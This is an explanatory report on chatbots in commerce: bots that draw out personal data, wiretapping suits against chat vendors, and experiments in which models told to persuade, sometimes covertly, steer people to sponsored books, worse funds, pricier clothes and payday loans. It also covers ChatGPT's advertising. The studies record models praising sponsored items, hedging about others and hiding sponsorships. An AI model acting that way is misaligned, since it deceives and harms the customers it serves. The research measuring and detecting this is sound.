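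All three kinds of prying bot asked for personal data about equally often, so their manner probably explains why people felt so differently about them. Participants complained of intrusive questions in about a third of conversations with direct bots and a fifth of those with user-benefits bots. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Another, who wanted advice about changing jobs, had to repeat the question after the bot asked for their name and age. Nobody reported discomfort with a reciprocal bot. Its questions followed from what the person had just said, so they seemed part of the help. Participants trusted these bots about as much as the benign ones, although a few found the bots' stories fake.

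People also lied less to the reciprocal bots. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, of whom 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits bot, 4 to a reciprocal bot and 3 to a benign one. A firm may well prefer to get less information if more of it is true. The largest of the three models also drew out more information than the smaller ones. People noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as a greater privacy risk.

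The participants were paid, experienced survey-takers who may have trusted a university more than they would a shop. They also talked to the bot only once. Some of the reciprocal bots' success may have come from the promise of confidentiality, which a shop that passes its chats on could not honestly make. The rest of the method is harder to object to, because a good customer service bot would also show sympathy and ask relevant questions. A customer who meets a friendly bot cannot easily tell whether the firm wrote the questions to solve a problem or to fill in a profile.

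### Website chat and California's wiretapping law

The furniture shop may have rented its chat window from another company, which runs the software and keeps the conversations on its own servers. Customers have sued over such arrangements under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a decades-old law that forbids wiretapping and recording private communications without consent. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the defendants include insurers, dental chains, retailers and universities.

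The law exempts the parties to a conversation, because nobody can eavesdrop on their own conversation. Whether a chat vendor is exempt therefore depends on whether it counts as part of the shop or as an outsider listening in. Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes two tests that courts have used to decide this. Some courts ask whether the vendor is an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder that the shop has switched on. Others ask whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes, such as training its models. Under this capability test, a vendor can be an eavesdropper even if it has never used the data.

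The choice of test mattered when a customer named Taylor sued ConverseNow, which supplies an AI voice assistant that handles telephone calls to Domino's. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), ConverseNow argued that it was simply an extension of Domino's, which was a party to the call. Judge Susan Illston disagreed on 11 August 2025. She adopted the capability test and let the claims go forward (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

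A month earlier, a federal appeals court had sided with the shoe company Converse (no relation to ConverseNow) in a case about the outside vendor behind its website chat. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, welcomed the ruling, saying it made it much harder to "weaponize" the wiretapping law against businesses. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to because they came at different stages. Illston only had to decide whether Taylor's claims, if true, were enough for a lawsuit, while the appeals court was reviewing a judgment based on the evidence. A customer can therefore get a case started by alleging that a vendor could use the data, but still lose later for lack of proof.

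Newer suits extend the argument to other AI tools. *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that another federal judge refused in 2026 to dismiss wiretapping claims against Otter.ai, and that courts are considering similar claims about ChatGPT and Grok.

Crowell & Moring describe an earlier complaint in which a visitor to the website of Kroger, an American supermarket chain, alleged that the chain's chat vendor, Emplifi, let Meta mine the conversations for information about users' interests. The visitor also alleged that the chat window imitated Kroger's appearance, so that people thought they were talking only to the supermarket. If these allegations are true, Meta could have used what people typed in the chat to choose which ads to show them on Facebook.

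Firms reply that they need records to settle disputes and improve their service. A shop can use its transcripts to find the questions its bot keeps getting wrong. A vendor that learns from calls to many restaurants should get better at understanding accents and unusual orders, which helps the next caller and gives the vendor a better product to sell. But learning from calls can also count against the vendor in court, where, according to Holland & Knight (2026), plaintiffs often stress that a vendor used customers' data, or could use it, to improve its own models and services.

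Businesses have a stronger complaint about the penalties. The law sets damages of at least $5,000 per violation, and customers don't have to prove harm. A shop with 10,000 recorded chats could in theory owe $50 million, even if most of the chats were about late parcels. But hardly any customer could show that a stored conversation had harmed them, so a law that required proof of harm would produce very few cases.

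A firm can avoid wiretapping claims by asking for consent before the chat begins, and a customer in a hurry will probably click "agree". The firm can also run the chatbot itself. Because parties to a conversation are exempt, a wiretapping claim is then much harder to make, even if the firm studies every transcript. The law therefore puts more pressure on a small shop that rents its chatbot than on a large company that can build its own.

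## A shopping assistant told to promote certain books

A shop's chatbot can use what customers say they want to find the right product or to make a different one sound right. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well the second approach works. They ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and methods before collecting any data.

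### The experiments

Each participant chose one free book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers took the titles from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, so the catalogue contained few really bad choices.

A sponsored product is one that a shop promotes because the shop or the seller gains from the sale, rather than because it fits the customer best. In these experiments, the software chose the sponsored books at random, with no payment from publishers. It picked a fifth of the books each person saw, so the same novel could be sponsored for one reader and not for another.

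In a real shop it is hard to tell how much promotion adds to sales, because advertisers may promote products that would have sold well anyway. Marking books as sponsored at random removed this problem because, on average, the sponsored books were as good as the others and suited the reader's request equally well. Readers who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so any share clearly above that must be due to the promotion.

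In the first experiment, one group used an ordinary search page with ten results, including two unlabelled sponsored books at the top. A second group used a chatbot that answered requests with a row of five books, starting with the sponsored one, and showed the usual catalogue description for each. The third group's chatbot looked the same, but it wrote its own descriptions, and its system prompt included an instruction to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book.

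The second experiment tested two variations of the persuading bot. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, then saw the word "Sponsored" beside those books. The other group's bot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice. In all the chat groups, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five leading models of the time, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2).

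### What people chose

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Per 100 shoppers, above the 20 expected by chance | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2 | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 7 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 41 | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and label | 55.5% | 36 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 21 | 9.5% |

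Out of 100 shoppers, 22 chose a sponsored book from the search page and 27 chose one from the chatbot that only listed it first, a difference small enough to be chance. With the chatbot told to persuade, the number rose to 61, although the chat window looked the same. The increase came from the instruction to persuade, since replacing a search page with a conversation did little by itself.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate on the search page. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable, because the search page was a weak baseline. Its top positions had almost no effect, whereas real sellers pay for such positions and presumably benefit from them.

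The persuading bot's success rate ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in this version, and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't show which model is most persuasive.

### How the models argued

To learn how the bots had tried to persuade people, the researchers read a sample of conversations and listed eleven strategies, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three newer language models then checked all 1,207 conversations with persuading bots for these strategies, and the researchers counted a strategy only when all three models found it.

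The bot that was free to persuade openly used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, 96 percentage points more often than for the other books in the same conversation. It also more often tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points), made claims about their reputation that nobody could check against the catalogue (43 points), and used their popularity as a selling point (33 points). Demonstrably false praise, such as an inflated rating, was only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

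The bot added caveats or warnings to descriptions of the other books 55 percentage points more often than to those of sponsored books. The researchers' guide for classifying the descriptions gives "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow" as an example of a caveat. The bot also gave the other books flat descriptions, with no reason to be interested, 42 percentage points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

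These put-downs were more closely linked than praise to readers choosing the sponsored book. Readers were about 21 points more likely to choose it when the bot hedged about all the other books but never about the sponsored one than when it treated them equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Superlatives were so common that the researchers could hardly compare conversations with and without them. The models also chose their own tactics, so some of these links may reflect the kind of reader or request that prompted a tactic.

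A caveat about slow pacing may well be true, and a short description is not a lie. But a customer who reads only what the bot has written can't tell that the four other books would have sounded just as attractive if the bot had put the same effort into describing them. Rules against false claims would catch little of this, because the information asymmetry depends on what the bot leaves out.

The bot told to avoid notice hedged less and described the unsponsored books more fully. Although it was told to keep all descriptions similar in length, it still wrote 29 more words about the sponsored books.

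### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought had been favoured from a list of all the books they had seen. Their score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, so someone who picked one sponsored book and one other scored 50%. Those who said they had noticed no bias scored zero. Detection accuracy, in the last column of the table, is the average of all these scores.

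With the openly persuading bot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. The score was low mainly because most people didn't notice any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the bot had favoured.

Some people reported bias whichever shop they used. On the search page, 11.7% did, but their accuracy was 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The bot instructed to avoid notice sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search page, and 14.6% of its users reported bias, which is not significantly more than on the search page.

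Concealment also made the bot less persuasive. The extra sponsored choices fell from 41 per 100 shoppers to 21, so a firm would lose about half of the gain in return for fewer people noticing. A shop that depends on regular customers would have more reason to accept this than one that expects to see each customer only once.

The detection accuracy of 35.1% for the labelled version may understate how many people saw the labels. The survey asked about bias, and someone who saw "Sponsored" beside a book might reasonably answer that they had noticed none, because the shop had been open about the promotion. That answer would score zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but did not take it into account when they judged the bot's advice.

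In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner and colleagues had already reported steering that people don't notice, though Salvi and colleagues describe the early experiments as limited to simple choices or constrained laboratory settings.

### The book or a dollar

The researchers then offered each participant one dollar in place of the chosen book. If the bot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money, but the share who took it did not differ significantly between groups. The share who kept their book was 33.1% on the search page, 30.3% with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, and about 38% with each of the three persuading bots.

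The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored, and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3 points in the other chatbot group, but hardly changed in the search group. In the group with the openly persuading bot, 26 people gave up a book they had first kept, about one in six of those who had kept one, and 5 people switched the other way. After the disclosure, 32% to 34% of each persuasion group kept their book, compared with 32% of the search group.

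People in the labelled group changed their minds as often as the others, even though they read a warning at the start and saw labels throughout. They apparently learned something from the explanation at the end that they had not learned from the labels. The explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have annoyed people who would otherwise have been content with their choice.

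Because of a logistical problem, the researchers paid people the price of the book instead of sending it. They learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so everyone made their choices expecting to receive a book.

### Whether the readers lost anything

Salvi and colleagues conclude from the first dollar offer that the models had produced "genuine conviction". They may be right, but people can be convinced and still be harmed. Nobody had read the book yet, and a good sales pitch raises people's expectations of a product. A better test would have been to ask participants a month later whether they had finished the book and liked it.

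The offer also shows only whether someone values a book at more than a dollar. In the earlier example of the two vacuum cleaners, the customer who bought B would have refused a dollar to give it up, because B was worth 8 to them. But they would have been 2 better off with A.

Small losses could also disappear in the group averages. Compared with the search page, the persuading bot led about 39 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book. If those 39 had been 10 points less likely to keep their books, the figure for the whole group would have fallen by only about 4 points. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size. The confidence interval for the difference from the search page ran from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher.

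Sponsored books were marked at random, so they were no worse on average, but promoting them could still leave readers worse off. Suppose that the five books a reader sees are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars to them. Without promotion, a reader who judges well chooses the one worth 5. If a bot promotes one of the five at random and always succeeds, the reader gets a book worth 3 on average. Readers can lose in this way even if every book in the catalogue is good, because they no longer get their favourite.

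The losses in this experiment were probably tiny. Around two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books cost more than seven dollars on average, so most of them did not care much about any of the books. People with so little at stake may also be easier to persuade than people choosing a laptop with their own money. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of product in a single session, in a simplified shop where participants did not have to consider cost.

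A real shop would choose its sponsored products deliberately, not at random. It could promote whatever earned it the most, including products that were worse or more expensive than the alternatives. It could also match promotions to each customer's tastes. Salvi and colleagues expect this would make the bot more persuasive, but it might also leave customers with products they liked better.

### When the promoted product is worse

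In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds (funds that track a whole market). One fund was strictly better, so choosing the other was clearly a mistake. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

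In this experiment, almost 30% of people missed a better fund because of what the chatbot told them. A chatbot with the opposite instructions protected people from the same mistake, so a bank that wanted to help its customers would have good reason to use one. But the customers would still depend on which instructions the bank chose.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also gave people harmful options. In imagined situations, 233 participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to an AI agent, then rated the options again. In the financial situations, which included purchases, agents with a hidden aim moved people to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. With an agent that tried to help, people still moved to a harmful option in 28% of cases (36% according to the paper's abstract). People may therefore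 have been changing their minds quite freely, since no real money was at stake.

One version of the manipulative agent also had a list of established psychological tactics, but it did no better than the version with only the hidden aim, so a firm would not need expertise in psychology to write the instructions. Most people called both agents helpful, including 87% of those who used the simpler one for financial decisions.

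The effects have been more modest when people spent real money. In an experiment described in the online magazine ProMarket, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some ChatGPT or Gemini, and some a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. People with any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched, and the steering version raised spending by more than one euro on average. In one conversation about black T-shirts, it suggested investing "just a bit more" in something that would last longer.

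The clothes bought with a chatbot had no better customer ratings on Amazon than the others, from which Zac and Gal conclude that shoppers paid more without getting better quality. Star ratings are a rough measure, since a T-shirt for 14 euros and one for 9 can both get four and a half stars from buyers who expected different things. Zac and Gal also found that the ordinary chatbots, which nobody had told to raise spending, favoured established brands, while Amazon's own search tended to favour best-sellers. A customer can therefore pay more even when the chatbot's operator doesn't intend it.

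In the book experiment, by contrast, a chatbot without instructions to persuade changed little. One explanation is that the books all came from the same catalogue and were free to participants, so the chatbot could not lead them to spend more.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports more favourable results. In field experiments at an online retailer, generative AI tools increased the share of visitors who bought something by 1% to 22%, depending on the task, while the amount each buyer spent changed little. The paper attributes the increase to shoppers having less trouble finding and assessing products. Shoppers benefit if they found things they wanted, but higher sales alone don't show whether the tools served them better or were just more persuasive.

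A chatbot's influence also depends on the kind of decision. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), models explicitly instructed to manipulate people significantly changed what participants did with real money in financial tasks, but did not significantly change their behavior in tasks about health or public policy. None of these experiments shows how far a chatbot could influence somebody choosing a car or a mortgage.

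### What a "Sponsored" label does

A shop could address many of these worries by telling customers when a recommendation is paid for or serves the firm's interest. The most familiar form of this commercial disclosure is the word "Sponsored". In the book experiment, the warning and label together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%.

This difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the label may have protected a fair number of people or nobody. Even a fall of 15.2 points would have removed only a little more than a third of the bot's effect, and about 46 shoppers in 100 would still have chosen a sponsored book. The researchers also tested the two versions in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so small differences between the groups could have affected the result.

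The label did not make the bot less pushy. The bot used much the same tactics as before, and sometimes also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The researchers' guide gives the example "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception". On a search page, a shopper can skip a labelled result and read the next one, but in the chat, the same bot praised the labelled book and wrote the unlabelled, unenthusiastic descriptions of the other four.

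People can also miss an advertising label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Among those whose version carried a label, 49% noticed no ads. The label was in the bottom right corner of the page, and very few people clicked on it. Several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, which suggests that a label would work better as part of the conversation.

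Tang and colleagues also found a reason for firms to avoid labels. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the notice was shown, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A firm that labels its ads could therefore lose its customers' trust and still fail to inform about half of them.

Disclosure did not help in the investment experiment either. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome, but this did not reduce its influence. People may have assumed that a bank would still give sound advice, or they may have found the arguments convincing.

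More specific disclosure has reduced a chatbot's influence on political opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Without disclosure, it moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. For a third group, the researchers added a card that quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. The shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points.

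The card gave people much more detail than the word "Sponsored", including what the bot would try to do to them and that the bot had been instructed not to admit it. The experiment can't show which part mattered most, or whether the card would work as well when a bot is promoting a vacuum cleaner as when it is promoting a policy. People may be more on their guard in politics, and they may get used to such cards after seeing a few dozen.

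A shop is unlikely to disclose voluntarily that it has told its chatbot to "strongly nudge the user". If a law made it publish its instructions, it could choose milder words that had the same effect on the model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Salvi and colleagues go further, suggesting that firms might have to separate recommendations from their commercial aims, or that the law might restrict the persuasive techniques a shopping bot can use.

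### How much pushing a model needs

The instructions in the book experiment were unusually blunt. They told the models to persuade people "really strongly" and, in the versions without labels, added that participants had agreed to being deceived. A real shop could not truthfully tell its bot that customers had agreed to this. A model might refuse the same instructions from a real firm, or follow them less fully.

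Other tests suggest that many models will promote a sponsor's product under weaker instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how 23 models handle conflicts between the interests of a user and an advertiser. With only mild encouragement in their instructions, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

The result was different in a simulation described in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), in which a shopping agent asked simulated customers what mattered to them before recommending one of two products. A mild incentive to favour the sponsored product had no effect. The customers lost out only when the agent was explicitly told not to ask about the feature in which the rival product was better. The customers and their preferences were invented, so we can infer little about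 real shops from the size of the loss. But the method could plausibly work on a real person. For example, a bot that never asks about noise can recommend the louder vacuum cleaner without saying anything false.

Customers have at least one simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models, tried requests an ordinary user could make, and found that a short request for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. A table of flights would normally show every price, which makes it harder for a model to recommend a flight that costs twice as much without an obvious reason.

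The method would help less with the books, which differed mainly in style and subject. It also requires a customer to be suspicious before the advice begins, and most people in the book experiment were not suspicious even after it. A firm that learned of the method could tell its bot not to make tables, or to compare only the features in which the sponsored product does well.

Automated checks might be more practical. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in their shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. A consumer organisation could pose as a customer, collect a few thousand conversations and look for products that a bot praises too often. A bot instructed to be subtle would be harder to catch, and the organisation would still not know which products earned the shop the most.

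## Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has no retail goods of its own to sell through ChatGPT, but since February 2026 it has sold advertising space beside the chatbot's answers. Its leaders had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads*, a guide by the marketing agency Workshop Digital. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a trial of ads in the United States in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not affect answers, that conversations would be kept private from advertisers, and that it would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

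The trial began on 9 February. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

### Who sees ads and how OpenAI chooses them

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads may appear for people on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. More expensive plans have no ads, and neither do accounts that OpenAI knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. Ads appear below ChatGPT's answer, labeled and visibly separated from the text. OpenAI is also testing multi-image ads that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture.

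OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics.

OpenAI's system chooses an ad based on the topic and intent of the current conversation and the ad's text and landing page. Advertisers can add a "context hint" describing the conversations they want to appear in. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that these hints are limited to 280 characters and that advertisers cannot buy keywords as they can in search advertising. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages and runs the ad auction.

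*LLM Ads Explained* describes advertising in ChatGPT as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. Such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a mattress shop bids 4 euros per click with a relevance of 0.5, and a rival bids 3 euros with a relevance of 0.8. The rival wins by 2.4 to 2.0 although it bid less. It pays about 2.50 euros, the bid that would have tied the mattress shop's score. An advertiser with a well-matched product can therefore beat a richer one, which is also good for users.

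If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads.

### What advertisers learn and what users can turn off

OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name or email address. They get totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

More information flows in the other direction, from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls its "Pixel and Conversions API" important foundations for measuring and improving ads. Advertisers install tools like these so that their websites report what visitors did after clicking an ad, such as buying something. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI added partners that make this data easier to send. OpenAI can then learn what people bought as well as what they asked, while an advertiser knows only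 its own side of the sale.

A click on an ad can suggest to the advertiser what a person was discussing with ChatGPT. If a lender writes a context hint about people consolidating debts and gives that ad its own landing page, anyone who arrives there has probably been discussing debts. The lender can infer this without reading the conversation, and it may also learn the visitor's name if they fill in a form. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, which should limit this if they work well.

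Users can hide an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. If they turn personalisation off, OpenAI still shows them ads based on the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that, where OpenAI asks for consent to personalisation, people who decline still get ads based on the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type.

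People can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, using a Temporary Chat, or switching the Free plan to an ad-free version that allows fewer messages and lacks some tools, such as image generation. Meta offers no such setting for Meta AI.

### Beside the answer or inside it

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy, and the maker of one model has paid the company behind the assistant. The payment could affect what the person sees in three ways.

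OpenAI's design puts labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. For example, ChatGPT might recommend product A while the ad is for product B. The user can see who paid for the ad, compare it with the recommendation, and ignore the ad.

With paid ranking, the answer itself lists B first. The company could still put "Sponsored" next to B, because there is a particular product to label. Without a label, the user can look up prices and independent reviews, which may show that A is better value but not why B came first.

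When an answer is written to persuade, the payment affects the wording throughout. The assistant might describe B warmly and A flatly, as the book-shopping bot did with its sponsored and unsponsored titles. Or it might not mention B at all. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that advises someone to "invest in a good treadmill" because the dominant treadmill maker has paid for that advice. The user could check every fact in such an answer and find nothing wrong. To detect the payment's influence, they would need to see the answer the assistant would have given without it.

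Users also might not notice a drop in quality. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), another version of the study by Tang and colleagues, found that instructing a model to work ads into its replies lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

OpenAI has started to combine the first design with something closer to the third. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking the business's ad. Choi (2026) reports for the Korean site iNews24 that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. According to OpenAI's help page, when people message an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only what they send it directly. Customers therefore know who is paying, but not which facts the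 sponsor has told its agent to leave out.

Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. *LLM Ads Explained* reports that Google and Microsoft fill the ad space in their AI products from campaigns that advertisers already run with them, and that the AI search company Perplexity has given up ads. Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their ads could appear in Rufus. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads.

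### Whether anyone can check the promise

OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its answers. Consistent with this, ChatGPT by default has no access to the ads below its replies, so a user who wants to discuss one must first share it through a menu. OpenAI also has a good commercial reason to keep its promise, since users who stopped trusting the answers might leave.

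An outsider could try to test the promise by asking ChatGPT the same question with and without ads and counting how often it recommends an advertiser's product. But *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that repeated requests can return different products or sources. If a brand normally appeared in 30% of answers and sponsorship raised this to 33%, a researcher would need nearly 3,800 answers with ads and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

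Even a clear difference might have a cause other than advertising. People without ads may be using a paid plan with a different model, and firms that advertise heavily are often well-known brands that a neutral assistant would recommend anyway. Collecting answers through the interface that OpenAI sells to programmers would be cheaper, but *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* argues that audits should use the ordinary website, because consumers ask for recommendations there.

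Commercial influence could also come from sources other than advertisers. According to the same audit, the sources an assistant can draw on depend on its maker's licensing deals with publishers. A company paid by the click could train its model to steer more conversations towards shopping, without favouring any advertiser. OpenAI says it does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, but that is a different measure from how often they talk about buying things.

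Users have to take OpenAI's word that it is keeping its promise, unless an auditor gets access to the model's instructions, training and internal tests. None of this suggests that the company is breaking that promise.

### Models that work for a sponsor

Researchers have tested what models do when their instructions favour a sponsor. In a flight-booking test, Wu and colleagues had each model act as an assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines and mildly encouraged the model to favour them. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

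Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models recommended it more often to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background (64% of cases) than to disadvantaged customers (49%).

*Just Ask for a Table* examined the effect of wealth more closely with an older model, GPT-3.5. When the customer's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the share of sponsored recommendations rose by about 80 percentage points. Raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the share by at most 7 points. The model's recommendations seem to have depended far more on what the customer could afford than on what the company would earn. That protects poorer customers, but a customer who mentions a good salary may get worse advice.

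In another experiment, customers asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored rival, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice, yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

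The most worrying results concern payday loans, which are high-cost short-term loans. A customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so it could have left them out without disobeying. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model shown in the results did so in at least 60%. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and with ten open models, which did so in 958 of 1,000.

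In the flight test, asking for a table cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% across the ten open models, but this is little use to somebody who needs money today and isn't comparing offers. A firm can tell its model to put customers first, but Wu and colleagues found that even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A firm would have to test its bot to find out whether the instruction had worked.

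The exact percentages depend on the method. *Just Ask for a Table* used a language model to classify the answers, and the share of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies ranged from 47% to 71% depending on which model did the classifying. Newer models may also behave differently. In all these tests, the sponsorship was in the model's instructions, which OpenAI says it does not do. The results are therefore a better guide to bots built by travel sites and shops, and to what could happen if OpenAI changed its policy, than to ChatGPT as it works now.

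### What American regulators have said

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a staff blog post called "The Luring Test". It advised that people should know if an AI product's answer steers them towards a website, provider or product because of a commercial relationship. That advice would cover both paid ranking and answers written to persuade.

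Wired reported in March 2025 that the commission, under new leadership, had removed its business guidance from the Biden years, including this post. But the post was only advice, and the FTC Act still prohibits deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues cite the commission's 2020 complaint against LendEDU, a comparison website, as an example of the act's use against rankings that look objective but depend on payment. A company that secretly sold places in its AI assistant's recommendations would be doing much the same thing.

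A law against deception is harder to apply to the treadmill advice, which names no product and may be true. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that ordinary sponsorship labels depend on there being an ad that people can see. It proposes that users should be able to tell when payment has materially influenced what an assistant recommends. The FTC could check for such influence by demanding internal records, which users and researchers can't do, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

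### Companions and the cost of free access

Advice is harder to tell apart from advertising when the adviser feels like a friend. Companion chatbots are built to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. Fast Company Middle East argues that people who treat chatbots as companions or therapists can easily forget that companies create chatbots to make a profit. It adds that these companies have a motive to profile users thoroughly, because better profiles make ads more effective.

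People trust a friend's recommendation partly because the friend usually earns nothing from it. Suppose a companion chatbot remembers that its user has been sleeping badly and suggests a supplement. If the supplement's maker has paid for the suggestion, it is an advertisement, but the chatbot makes it in the same tone it used to sympathize the night before. A label might help, though the user may have mentioned the poor sleep only because the conversation seemed personal. A rule that applies only to advertising would also have to separate the sales pitch from the sympathy that made it persuasive.

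OpenAI's current design avoids the worst of this by keeping ads out of the answer. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that the company's safeguards also help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable conversations. These safeguards rely on software to recognise vulnerability, which it may miss when a lonely person is talking about something ordinary, such as recipes.

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it pays for free access. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and many users cannot or will not pay for a subscription. Ads give these users more messages and better tools than they would otherwise get. Anthropic can more easily refuse ads because it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. Somebody who can't afford a subscription gains little from an ad-free product with tight usage limits.

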